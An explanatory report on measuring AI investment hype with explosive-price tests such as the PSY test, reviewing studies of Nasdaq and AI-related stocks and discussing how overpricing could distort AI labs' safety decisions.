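# Measuring AI investment hype and its effect on safety decisions

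## What is a bubble, and what would it mean for one to distort safety decisions?

An investment bubble is a period in which buyers pay more for an asset than its future earnings can justify, because they expect to sell it for even more. Since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models reached the public, economists have argued over whether investment in artificial intelligence is a bubble. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts AI-related capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) at about $765 billion in 2026. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman, Krugman called himself "surprisingly uncertain". Bernstein thought AI was "probably a bubble" and also expected it to raise productivity, perhaps transformatively. Furman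 said he takes different sides on different days.

Whether AI investment is a bubble matters for safety because some of the companies receiving the money also decide how much care to take with the technology. An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Its safety decisions are choices about testing, release, security, safety staff and safety research that trade speed or money against risk. People often confuse the claim that investors have overpriced these companies with the claim that the money changes their safety decisions, but either could be true without the other.

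### Price and fundamental value

A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime and the future payment may never arrive. Investors therefore discount future cash. For example, suppose a machine will pay its owner $110 in one year and $121 in two years, and then break for good. An investor who could earn 10% a year on something equally risky divides the $110 by 1.10 once and the $121 by 1.10 twice. Each payment is worth $100 in today's money, so the machine is worth $200.

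A share has no last payment, but if its payments grow at a steady rate for ever, their discounted sum equals next year's payment divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth rate. A share that will pay $5 next year, with 5% growth and a required return of 10%, is worth 5 ÷ 0.05, or $100. At 7% growth it is worth $167. Raising the growth forecast by two percentage points therefore raises the value by two thirds, and nobody knows a young industry's growth rate to within two points.

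Fundamental value is the cash an asset can reasonably be expected to pay, discounted for time and risk. A bubble is the part of the price above fundamental value that exists because buyers expect to resell the asset. Economists write this as P = F + B, where P is the price, F is fundamental value and B is the bubble. If the $100 share trades at $130 because buyers expect to resell it, F is $100 and B is $30.

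### Why a bubble can last

The extra $30 pays no dividend, so investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow as fast as their other investments. At a required return of 10%, it must be worth $33 on average next year. If investors think it has a one-in-five chance of disappearing each year, it must reach about $41 next year if it survives, since four fifths of $41.25 is $33. Economists call this a rational bubble. Every buyer can know that the price exceeds fundamental value and still have a reason to buy, because the growth compensates for the risk of a crash.

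A weak point of this account is that such a bubble needs an asset that never expires, as Scheinkman and Xiong (2002) note in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*. If the last day is known, nobody would pay extra on that day, so nobody would pay extra the day before, and so on back to the present. Yet bubbles do occur in assets with an expiry date. Xiong (2013), in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, describes the put warrants that 18 Chinese companies issued between 2005 and 2008, which gave holders the right to sell the company's stock at a set price. A stock market boom soon made most of them almost certain to expire worthless, which anyone could work out from the share price. Traders kept buying them anyway, and on an average day each warrant changed hands more than three times. At its peak, one warrant's price was higher than the most it could ever pay out.

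Scheinkman and Xiong explain such prices by disagreement among investors. Suppose all investors think a share is worth $100 today, and that next month half of them will think it worth $120 and the other half $80. Nobody knows in advance which half they will be in. Whoever owns the share next month will either value it at $120 or be able to sell it to someone who does. So it is worth nearly $120 to every investor today, although none of them expects it to earn more than $100. The difference is the value of an option to resell, and the next buyer acquires the same option.

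The example works only if the people who think the share is worth $80 cannot act on their opinion. In a free market they could sell short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later, hoping the price has fallen. Their selling would lower the price. But a short seller has to find a lender, pay a fee, and withstand losses if the price keeps rising in the meantime. Xiong describes how professional traders who recognise a bubble may still hold back, because one who bets against it early and alone can lose heavily while it grows, and clients who see the losses may withdraw their money before the trade becomes profitable.

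The internet boom of the late 1990s offers evidence that these limits matter. Ofek and Richardson's *DotCom Mania* found that internet stocks were harder and costlier to borrow than other stocks, and that institutions such as pension funds held fewer of them, which left more optimistic private investors to set prices. Lock-up agreements also barred many company insiders from selling for a period after their company went public. When the lock-ups ended, internet shares fell by as much as 33% against the index over six months. Ofek and Richardson link the collapse of 2000 to an unusually large number of lock-ups ending around the same time, though rising interest rates and dwindling cash at the companies may also have contributed. Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong's *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* reaches a compatible result in theory, that a bubble can grow larger when there are fewer shares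 to trade. The same conditions could easily arise in AI, because a company that has not yet listed has no public shares for a pessimist to borrow, and a newly listed one usually has few.

*Speculative Asset Prices* (Shiller, 2014) compares the optimism behind a bubble to an epidemic, in which news of rising prices stirs enthusiasm that spreads from person to person. Stories that seem to justify the rise spread with it, and the enthusiasm draws in people who envy others' gains even though they doubt the stories.

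### The joint-test problem

Nobody can observe fundamental value, so an analyst needs a model of what a share should be worth before calling it overpriced. Eugene Fama, the economist most associated with the view that markets price assets efficiently, told Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, "You need a model that tells you how prices get formed." Any test for a bubble is therefore a joint test of the price and the model, and a price above the model's estimate may mean that either the market or the model is wrong.

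Whether prices look like a bubble can depend heavily on the valuation model, as the late 1990s show. Most economists regard the period as a textbook bubble, but *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2004) argues that it was not necessarily one, because uncertainty about growth can justify higher prices. In the earlier example, a share pays $5 and investors require a 10% return. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, average growth is still 5%, but the share is worth $62.50 in the slow case and $250 in the fast one, an average of about $156. The $130 price that seemed to include a $30 bubble now looks cheap. Using a fuller model in which competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits, Pastor and Veronesi calculated how uncertain investors must have been to pay the peak prices of March 2000. They judged that level of uncertainty high but plausible,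 partly because it also fitted how wildly share prices swung.

Their argument is serious and hard to refute, because a small chance of an enormous payoff can justify almost any price. In their simplified example, with a required return of 20%, possible growth rates run from about 6% to just under 20%, and the highest outcomes account for much of the value. Furman applied the same reasoning to AI when he told Krugman that Anthropic's valuation can be justified without a high probability that the company will take over everything in the world. He was also wary of his own judgement, because he called Tesla a bubble in April 2017 and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Statistical tests also have trouble distinguishing a bubble from a justified rise in prices. In *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which a real technology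 spreads and no bubble exists, and found that the standard test nearly always indicated one.

Occasionally, market prices alone can show that a stock is mispriced, without a model of its value. In early 2000 the electronics company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of handheld organisers, to the public. At the price of those shares, the 95% that 3Com still owned was worth $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. No forecast of Palm's earnings could reconcile the two figures, and the gap lasted because traders struggled to borrow Palm shares and sell them short. Few companies allow such a direct comparison. For the rest, Wang and Chen recommend calling something a bubble only when several kinds of evidence agree, which lowers the risk of error without removing it.

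### Hype, and real technologies at the wrong price

Hype means expectations, whether stated or implied by prices, that exceed what the available evidence supports. It often feeds a bubble, but either can occur without the other. A pension fund that buys a share to keep for thirty years, based on a wildly optimistic revenue forecast, is acting on hype without any thought of resale. The traders in Chinese warrants were in a bubble with hardly any hype, since the warrants were plainly worthless. In both cases the asset is overpriced, meaning that its price exceeds its fundamental value. Whether expectations count as hype depends on what people could have known at the time, so a reasonable forecast that later fails was not hype.

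Investors can overprice a technology that turns out to be important. According to Ofek and Richardson, internet shares returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. By then, about 400 internet companies made up 6% of the value of the American stock market and a fifth of its trading. Those gains were gone by the end of 2000. The Nasdaq index, which is heavy with technology companies, fell from 5,048 in March 2000 to 1,114 in October 2002, the same level as in August 1996. Over those same years, the internet was becoming part of nearly every business. Amazon survived the crash and became one of the world's largest companies, while many of its peers vanished. Krugman argues that the internet was very important, but that those who spent heavily on it captured little of the gain.

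So even strong evidence that AI works cannot settle whether AI shares are fairly priced, because customers may keep most of the benefit or competition may drive down profits. A fall in prices would not settle it either, because sound investments also fall, and Shiller points out that the market booms that ended in 1929, 2000 and 2007 each reinflated within a few years.

### The layers of the AI industry

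AI businesses differ widely in their finances, and Wang and Chen argue for judging them separately. Chip makers are in the strongest financial position. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, reported revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter of 2026, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. It is unclear whether the shortage that supports its margins will last, because a few customers place most of the orders and may order twice what they need when supplies are tight.

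Those customers are largely cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power. They have other profitable businesses to fall back on, but part of their spending is defensive. A cloud company may build data centres to avoid losing clients to a rival, and earn a poor return on them.

Labs are harder to value. Their revenue is growing fast, but so is the cost of training and running models, and customers can easily switch between models. Outsiders often cannot see the terms of private labs' fundraising. Some of those terms may involve circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products, so the investment comes back as sales. Application start-ups, which build products on top of the labs' models, vary the most. Some are deeply integrated into their clients' businesses, while others sell a simple product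 that a competitor could copy in weeks.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in places, with the risk mainly in private labs, thin application companies and speculative data-centre projects. If they are right, overpricing is most likely in the same layer where most of the consequential safety decisions are made. The layers also depend on one another. Chip makers' solid revenue comes from spending by cloud companies and labs, so chip orders would shrink too if investors stopped funding the labs. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its parent company earns large profits from other businesses.

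### What distortion means

A bubble distorts a safety decision when the company would have decided differently had prices across the industry matched fundamental value. In this comparison, everything else stays the same, including the technology, the staff, the law and the public mood.

Share prices can affect such decisions by changing how much of a company its owners must give up to raise money. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion from investors who value it at $500 billion. Its existing owners give up 2% of the company. If the lab's fundamental value were $250 billion, they would have to give up 4% to raise the same sum at a fair price, and they might well raise less, build less and release later. They might also hire fewer safety researchers. A bubble can therefore distort safety decisions in either direction, and the definition does not assume that it makes companies less careful.

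Overpricing could also change managers' incentives. In their model of disagreeing investors, Scheinkman and Xiong show that managers can gain from steps that would be pointless in a market without overpricing, such as changing the company's name, because publicity gives investors more to disagree about and so raises the share price. A lab in that position would have a reason to rush out an eye-catching AI model, largely regardless of what it would earn. We would need evidence, not just theory, to know whether any lab has done so.

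Heavy investment can change safety decisions even without mispricing. For example, a lab might cut its testing of a new model from eight weeks to four because a well-funded rival is about to release one. If investors are funding the rival on a sound estimate of enormous profits, the shorter test results from money and competition, and would happen even at correct prices. If the rival could raise its funds only from people hoping to resell their shares at a higher price, the shorter test is a distortion. The two cases look identical from outside and expose the public to the same extra risk, but they need different remedies. A fall in prices to fundamental value would remove the pressure in the second case but not in the first, where restoring the four weeks would require something other than the market, such as a law or an agreement between the labs.

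## How does a test for explosive prices work?

Because nobody can observe fundamental value, econometricians have looked for bubbles by studying how prices move. A bubble has to keep growing or investors will not hold it. In the earlier example of a $30 bubble with a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year, the bubble must grow about 2.7% a month for as long as it survives. This growth compounds, so the further the price has moved from its old level, the faster it moves away. Economists call such a price explosive.

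Peter Phillips, an econometrician at Yale University, developed the standard test for explosive prices with several co-authors. *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets* (Phillips and Shi, 2018) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas uses it to monitor 23 housing markets around the world. Economists at the monetary authorities of Hong Kong, Colombia and Israel have used it to look for property bubbles in their own economies.

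### Random walks and explosive series

In a simple model of a normal market, a price follows a random walk, in which this month's price equals last month's price plus an unpredictable shock. This is written yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where y is the price and ε is the shock. The price's typical distance from its starting level grows only with the square root of time. If the monthly shocks are usually about 5 points, the price will typically be about 25 points from its starting level after 25 months and about 50 points after 100 months.

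An explosive series follows almost the same equation, yₜ = δyₜ₋₁ + εₜ, but with a coefficient δ slightly greater than one. Suppose δ is 1.03 and y measures the price's distance from its old level. The distance then tends to grow by 3% a month, so a gap of 25 points would become about 50 points in 23 months and about 100 in 47.

*Financial Bubble Implosion and Reverse Regression* (Phillips and Shi, 2017) estimates a monthly coefficient of 1.042 for the Nasdaq index from 1995 to 1999. At that rate, the gap between the index and its normal level doubles in about 17 months. Daily data for the same years give a coefficient of 1.001, because a price has less time to grow in a day than in a month. For the crash year of 2000, the monthly coefficient was 0.721, so the index tended to lose more than a quarter of its remaining gap each month.

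Share prices also tend to rise over decades because companies grow and pay larger dividends, so researchers often test the ratio of price to dividends. Ordinary growth raises both and largely cancels out, so an explosive ratio means that prices are growing faster than dividends.

### The regression

To estimate the coefficient, researchers subtract last month's price from both sides of the equation and add a constant:

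Δyₜ = μ + ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is this month's change in price, μ is the constant, and ρ equals δ − 1. The coefficient ρ is zero in a random walk, where last month's price doesn't help predict this month's change, and positive in an explosive series, where larger rises tend to follow higher prices. If ρ is 0.03, a price 100 points above its old level tends to gain 3 points in the next month, and one 200 points above it tends to gain 6. Researchers usually add the previous few months' changes to the equation so that they don't mistake short-lived momentum for explosive growth.

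They then divide the estimate of ρ by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance. An estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a statistic of 3. Economists call this the augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) statistic, after the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller. They normally use it to look for a negative ρ, which means that a series tends to return to its average. The bubble test is right-tailed instead. Its null hypothesis, or starting assumption, is that ρ is zero, and only a large positive statistic counts as evidence against it.

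For one long sample, the 5% threshold for the test statistic is close to zero, rather than the usual one-sided threshold of about 1.64. It is lower because the estimate of ρ tends to come out below zero when the data are a random walk. The threshold rises when researchers pick the largest of many statistics, as in all the methods below.

### From one window to thousands

A single regression over a long history can miss a bubble that has burst. High prices come before further rises during the boom and before steep falls during the crash. These two patterns can cancel out, so the estimate of ρ ends up near or below zero.

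Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, dealt with this by running the regression many times. The first window of data starts at the first observation and covers only a short stretch. Each later window has the same start and one more observation. With 100 months of data and a smallest window of 19 months, the windows cover months 1 to 19, 1 to 20, and so on up to 1 to 100, which makes 82 regressions. The test statistic is the largest of the 82:

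SADF = the largest ADF(1, e), for every end month e from 19 to 100

Some of these windows end near the top of the boom, before the crash can mask it.

The fixed start causes trouble when a market has had more than one bubble. Suppose prices boomed and crashed between months 20 and 40, and a second boom began in month 70. Every window that reaches the second boom also contains the first crash, which drags down the estimate of ρ. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, therefore let the start of the window move as well. Their method, known from their initials as the PSY test, uses every window of at least the minimum length:

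GSADF = the largest ADF(s, e), for every end month e from 19 to 100 and every start month s from 1 to e − 18

A series of 100 months requires 3,403 regressions, which a computer can run easily. Applied to the long history of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the PSY test identified the well-known booms and collapses. The 2011 method found far fewer, as did CUSUM, a rival procedure based on cumulative sums. In a second paper with the same title, Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015) derived the theory of the dating method and ran simulations in which the new version also performed better. The test's inventors made these comparisons themselves, though the advantage of a moving start is clear from the arithmetic.

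The GSADF statistic shows whether explosive behaviour occurred at some point in the sample. To find out when, researchers use a backward version that produces one statistic for each month. They fix the end of the window at that month, try every possible start, and take the largest statistic. For month 60 of the sample, the start can be any month from 1 to 42. If the window starting in month 40 gives the largest statistic, 2.4, then the backward statistic for month 60 is 2.4. Since it uses no data from after month 60, an analyst could have calculated it at the time.

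Phillips, Shi and Yu also proposed that the smallest window, as a share of the sample, be 0.01 plus 1.8 divided by the square root of the number of observations. For 100 observations, that is 0.01 + 0.18, or a window of 19 observations. For the 547 months in Phillips and Shi's study of the S&P 500, it is 47 months. Very short windows give erratic estimates, while long ones can miss a brief bubble. The test gives no result until the first window is complete. The S&P 500 data begin in January 1973, and the first result is for November 1976. The test cannot be used on a private company, because it has no regular market price.

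### Critical values

The largest of 3,403 statistics will often be high by luck. To find out how high, researchers simulate thousands of random walks that contain no bubble and run the whole search on each. The 5% critical value is the number that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of these simulations.

This works well if the artificial histories resemble a normal market. But real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Sarkar and Wells (2026) argue in *Is There an AI Bubble?* that thresholds based on steady volatility can cause a test to flag turbulence as a bubble. Repeating the test every month also adds chances for a false alarm. If the monthly results were independent, a test with a 5% error rate would give at least one false alarm in two years about 71% of the time. Neighbouring months share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

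Phillips and Shi address both problems with a bootstrap, a technique that builds artificial data out of the real data:

1. Fit the regression to the real series with ρ set to zero, and keep the errors, which are the parts of each month's change that the equation leaves unexplained.
2. Build an artificial series. For each month, pick one of those errors at random, multiply it by a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, and add the result to the running total.
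3. Calculate the backward statistic for each month of a chosen period, such as two years, and keep only the highest.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 999 times.
5. Take the value that 95% of the 999 highest statistics fall below.

The chance of a false alarm is then about 5% for the two years as a whole.

### Dating an episode by hand

Date-stamping means estimating when an explosive episode began and ended. Under the basic rule, an episode starts in the first month when the backward statistic exceeds its critical value, and ends in the first later month when it drops below. A minimum duration excludes brief spikes. Phillips, Shi and Yu set this minimum as the logarithm of the sample size times a multiplier that depends on whether the data are monthly, quarterly or annual. With 100 observations and a multiplier of one, the minimum is between four and five observations. Phillips and Shi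 used a simpler rule in their simulations. The statistic had to stay above its critical value for three observations in a row to count as an episode, and below it for two in a row to mark the end.

The invented figures below continue the example of month 60 and follow the simpler rule.

| Month | Backward statistic | Critical value | Above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No |
| 55 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Yes |
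| 56 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| 57 | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| 58 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 59 | 1.7 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 60 | 2.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 61 | 2.9 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 62 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 63 | 0.9 | 1.1 | No |
| 64 | 0.3 | 1.1 | No |
| 65 | −0.4 | 1.1 | No |

The test statistic is above its critical value in month 55 but not in month 56, so month 55 does not count as an episode. The statistic is above its critical value in months 58, 59 and 60, so an episode starts in month 58. It is below in months 63 and 64, so the episode ends in month 63. Without a minimum duration, the same figures would give two episodes, one of them lasting only a month.

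Someone following the market in real time would have learned these dates late. The statistic for month 58 looked no more alarming than the one for month 55, and the start became certain only after month 60. The end in month 63 became certain only after month 64.

The choice of rule affects published results too. Phillips and Shi set no minimum duration in their S&P 500 example. The dates they list for the dot-com boom run from January 1996 to October 2000, with several gaps and two episodes that last a single month, in January and May 1996. They treat these episodes as one bubble, which is a sensible reading of the chart but still a judgement.

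### The Nasdaq boom of the 1990s

In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Phillips and colleagues answered in hindsight with their 2011 test, dating the start of the Nasdaq's explosive behaviour to mid-1995, well over a year before the speech.

Later studies of the same boom produced quite different dates. Phillips and Shi ran the PSY test on the Nasdaq's price-dividend ratio from 1973 to 2013 and put the start in December 1996, the month of Greenspan's speech. Sarkar and Wells, whose version allows for changing volatility, put the start in April 1995 and the end in September 2000. Chen and colleagues applied the standard PSY test and found a brief signal in May 1996, then nothing until the main episode, which ran from November 1999 to March 2000.

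Each of these studies finds that the Nasdaq was explosive in the months before its peak in March 2000, but their dates for the start of the main episode are more than four years apart. The estimated start date depends heavily on the choice of price series, sample and threshold. An investor who sold on a signal dated mid-1995 would have missed the entire climb to the peak, when the index was about four and a half times its August 1996 level. A signal dated November 1999 would have given about four months' notice of the peak.

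The end of a boom is hard to date because prices rarely collapse in a single month. Phillips and Shi run the series backwards, so that a crash looks like a period of explosive growth and the same test can find it. On the Nasdaq data, this put the start of the collapse in February 2000 and the return to normal behaviour in December 2000. The method needs data from after the crash has begun, so it is mainly useful for studying past crashes. An analyst can also run it backwards from the latest month to check whether a correction is under way.

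All these studies came years after the crash, when researchers already knew that a good test should find a bubble. The Nasdaq results show that the method can detect a famous bubble, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on a boom whose outcome is still unknown.

### Error rates and delays

Simulations test the method more fairly, because the researcher knows exactly when each artificial bubble begins and ends. Phillips and Shi generated 2,000 histories of 100 observations each, with random shocks matched to the S&P 500's price-dividend ratio. In every history, a bubble started 40 observations in and lasted for 20. Its coefficient was about 1.063, so without the shocks the price would multiply by about 3.4 over those 20 observations, or 20 months if each observation is a month.

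The method placed the start of the bubble inside the true bubble period in about 86% of the histories. In the others it missed the bubble or signalled at the wrong time. The estimated start came six observations late on average, by which point such a bubble would have raised the price by about 44%. Confirming it under the three-in-a-row rule takes two more observations, so an analyst would typically learn of a 20-month bubble about eight months after it began.

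The delay in detecting the end of a bubble depended on how it burst. On average, the estimated end was one observation late after a sudden crash, three observations late after a bumpier collapse spread over 10 observations, and eleven late after a smooth decline lasting 20. In the last case, the test would still have signalled a bubble after prices had been falling for most of a year.

Real bubbles may be harder or easier to detect than the simulated ones. The Nasdaq's estimated coefficient of 1.042 was lower than the simulated one, and slower growth is harder to tell from a random walk. But the Nasdaq boom lasted about five years, which gave the test far more data. The proof that the estimated dates converge on the true ones offers limited reassurance, because it requires the false-alarm rate to shrink towards zero as the sample grows, but analysts often fix it at 5%. The proof also needs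 stricter conditions when a bubble deflates slowly.

Any method of this kind detects explosive prices only after a delay. The regression compares changes in price with the price level, so it needs a stretch of accelerating growth before it can detect anything. It cannot identify the conditions that lead to a bubble or estimate when one will burst.

### What an explosive price can mean

A statistic above its critical value means that the price has recently moved in a way that a random walk rarely does. Phillips and Shi acknowledge that economists have no agreed theory of how bubbles form and end, so the test describes a pattern that many mechanisms could produce, including crowd psychology and a rational response to new information about productivity. Wang and Chen likewise write that such tests can identify explosive prices but cannot prove irrationality.

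Crashes can produce the pattern too. In the S&P 500 study, the test also signalled from October 2008 to February 2009, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Share prices were falling steeply, and an accelerating fall departs from a random walk much as a boom does. An analyst has to look at the chart to tell a crash from a boom.

Phillips and Shi also applied the test to the gap between the interest rates on German government bonds and those on the bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. This gap widens when investors fear that the five countries will not repay. The test gave a signal from May 2010 to August 2012, at the height of the euro area's debt crisis. Investors were pricing in a danger of default, which can raise the statistic even if nobody is buying in the hope of reselling at a higher price.

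Prices may also accelerate for sound reasons if a new technology makes profits grow faster for some years. Chen and colleagues obtained bubble signals this way in simulated markets that had no bubble.

The test can also miss an overpriced share. If the over-optimistic pension fund in the earlier example and others like it never revised their forecasts, a share might trade at 30% above its fundamental value for years while its price rose no faster than the business grew. The test would show nothing unusual in any of those months.

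## Do the tests find a bubble in AI stocks?

Researchers who have tested AI-related stocks for explosive prices disagree about the market as a whole but mostly agree about Nvidia. Some found bubbles in the Nasdaq index and in nearly every large technology stock. Others found nothing unusual in the index since 2020, and argued that the standard test can falsely detect a bubble during turbulence or real technological progress. All found that Nvidia's share price was explosive in 2024, though one group could explain this by the growth of Nvidia's business.

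These results are for listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the periods studied, so the tests cover their suppliers, backers and rivals, including Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. None of the data go past mid-2026.

### Bubbles in most large technology stocks

*Speculative Bubbles in the Recent AI Boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) applies the PSY test to the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" stocks (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. For the individual stocks, the paper controls for market and industry movements, so that a stock would not count as a bubble merely because its whole sector was rising.

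The tests found explosive episodes in the index and in all seven stocks between January 2017 and December 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Nvidia and Microsoft had the longest episodes, and Nvidia and Tesla had the fastest growth. From December 2022 to January 2025, the tests again found bubbles in the index and in every stock except Apple.

They also estimated how far each price departed from a random walk. Econometricians call a series mildly explosive when its autoregressive coefficient is distinctly above one, and local to unity when the coefficient is so close to one that the two are hard to distinguish even in a long sample. Only Nvidia and Tesla were mildly explosive, and only in 2017–2021. Since the release of ChatGPT, every price has been local to unity. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2026) held to their view in a follow-up paper, *From Innovation to Speculation*. They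 report clear signs of exuberance in most of the seven stocks, concentrated in a few such as Nvidia, and warn that people who own index funds are less diversified than they may think.

Maghyereh and Awartani (2025), in *The speculative tech bubbles of US artificial intelligence sector*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They ran the PSY test on the daily ratio of dividends to share price for 12 companies from January 2014 to January 2025. They rejected the hypothesis of no bubble at the 10% level or better for every company except Salesforce. Nvidia's statistic was 9.06 and Tesla's was 7.96, far above the 1% threshold of 3.17.

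That tally overstates the evidence about AI, because a rejection means only that an episode occurred at some point in 11 years. Apple's episodes all fell between January 2020 and February 2021, and the last episodes for Alphabet and Tesla ended in January 2022. Nvidia and Meta had the most pronounced episodes after 2022, and Nvidia's main one ran from 8 January to 29 August 2024. Using the same method on the S&P 500, Maghyereh and Awartani found one episode, which lasted 20 trading days in early 2018.

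It is also unclear how Maghyereh and Awartani calculated a dividend-based ratio for Tesla, Amazon, Netflix and ServiceNow, which had never paid a dividend. They found that a bubble signal was more likely when forecasts of a company's earnings were higher. They interpret this as excessive optimism, but it would also happen if investors were responding sensibly to better prospects.

### Allowing for changing volatility

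If a share that usually moves 1% a day starts moving 4% a day, a few lucky weeks can look like accelerating growth even if the price is still a random walk. Sarkar and Wells tried to prevent such false alarms by simulating random walks whose volatility changes over time and using the results to set their thresholds. They studied daily prices for 12 companies, six large technology firms and six from the chip industry and related businesses.

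Their method follows the 2011 test, in which every window starts on the same date, and allows for only one bubble per stock. With 1,000 days of data, an episode begins when the statistic rises above about 0.69 and stays there for two months. They say the 2011 test would use a threshold of about 0.02. An episode ends when the statistic falls below about 3.45 and stays there for a month. They set this threshold much higher than the starting one because a past boom stays in every later window and keeps the statistic high.

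The table shows which stocks each test classified as explosive.

| Company | 2018–20, new test | 2018–20, 2011 test | 2022–26, new test | 2022–26, 2011 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alphabet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tesla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
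| TSMC (makes advanced chips) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broadcom (designs chips) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ASML (makes chip-making machines) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Micron (makes memory chips) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Palantir (sells data-analysis software) | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The 2011 test flagged 10 of 11 companies in the earlier period and 11 of 12 in the later one, while the new test flagged one in the earlier period and six in the later one. About a tenth of the simulated random walks exceeded the new test's threshold, so one false alarm among a dozen stocks would be unsurprising. Six are harder to attribute to chance, although AI stocks tend to move together, which makes several false alarms at once more likely than for unrelated companies.

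Sarkar and Wells call the older test's results economically implausible, but their sense of what is plausible cannot settle the dispute over how widespread the exuberance was. Their simulations are better evidence. When they planted a bubble in artificial data with steady volatility, the new test correctly identified its start in 81% of cases and the 2011 test in 73%. With the most erratic volatility, the conditions the new test was designed for, the gap was smallest, at 66% against 62%. The new test therefore seems better in general, but only slightly better in those conditions.

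Sarkar and Wells found no significant episode on the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2026. Among individual stocks, they found episodes that began in September 2025 for TSMC and in October 2025 for Alphabet and Micron, and that were still running when their data ended. These episodes began after the samples of Basele and colleagues and of Maghyereh and Awartani ended, so they do not contradict either study. They are also statistically weak, because of the 95% confidence intervals Sarkar and Wells calculated for each stock's coefficient over 2022–2026, only Micron's lay entirely above one.

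Sarkar and Wells give two sets of dates for the Nvidia episode: January to August 2024, and November 2023 to September 2024. The shorter version almost matches the dates that Maghyereh and Awartani found. Sarkar and Wells support the longer one by noting that it began after unexpectedly strong earnings in November 2023 and ended after the August 2024 results. This timing is ambiguous evidence for a bubble, because a share price should also rise when a company earns more than investors expected. The episode also did not end in a crash. By their own figures, Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, two months after the supposed collapse.

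The table also does not show how much the volatility problem affects the PSY test, which Sarkar and Wells did not run. Maghyereh and Awartani ran it with the bootstrap that Phillips and Shi designed to handle changing volatility, and still flagged 11 of 12 companies. Sarkar and Wells object that this bootstrap assumes steady volatility. Applying both sets of thresholds to the same prices would help settle this.

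### A boom without a bubble

Even with perfect thresholds, a test may flag a price that is rising for good reasons. Suppose investors learn that a new technology will earn a company an extra $100 in ten years. At a required return of 10%, that payment adds about $38.55 to the company's value today and $42.41 next year, rising to $100 when the payment arrives. This part of the price grows by 10% a year, as a rational bubble with no risk of bursting would, even though it comes entirely from a real future payment.

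Chen and colleagues built a model around this effect. In their model, a technology adds to the growth of dividends for a limited time. The extra growth starts at zero, rises to a peak as companies adopt the technology, and falls back to zero as it matures, which gives it the shape of a hump. Investors know what is coming and pay for it in advance. The technology's effect on the logarithm of the price-dividend ratio is

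T = g₁ + 0.95g₂ + 0.95²g₃ + …

where g₁ is the extra growth in the next period, g₂ the extra growth in the period after that, and so on. The factor of 0.95 discounts gains that are further away. As the boom approaches, T rises, and once most of the gains have arrived it falls. The ratio therefore climbs and collapses like a bubble, but dividends stay permanently higher.

Chen and colleagues simulated 200 such markets for each size of hump and ran the PSY test at the 5% level. Their main result, that the test wrongly finds a bubble in 93% to 100% of cases, applies to a hump that peaks at 15 percentage points of extra growth per period. The table shows how much the result depends on the size of that peak. Its second column is calculated from the total extra growth, which in logarithms is half the peak times the 120 periods the hump lasts.

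| Peak extra growth per period | Final dividends, compared with no technology | False alarms using prices | False alarms using the price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 4.5% | 2% |
| 2 points | 3.3 times higher | 6% | 3% |
| 4 points | 11 times | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| 8 points | 120 times | 34% | 64% |
| 15 points | 8,100 times | 93.5% | 100% |

No technology has multiplied the dividends of a stock index by 8,100. Chen and colleagues defend the 15-point peak by noting that the earnings of the Magnificent Seven grew by 30% to 50% a year in 2023 and 2024. But those are annual rates, so the comparison holds only if each period in the model is a year, and then the technology would take 120 years to spread. If the periods are months, as in their Nasdaq data, growth at the peak is 15 points higher per month.

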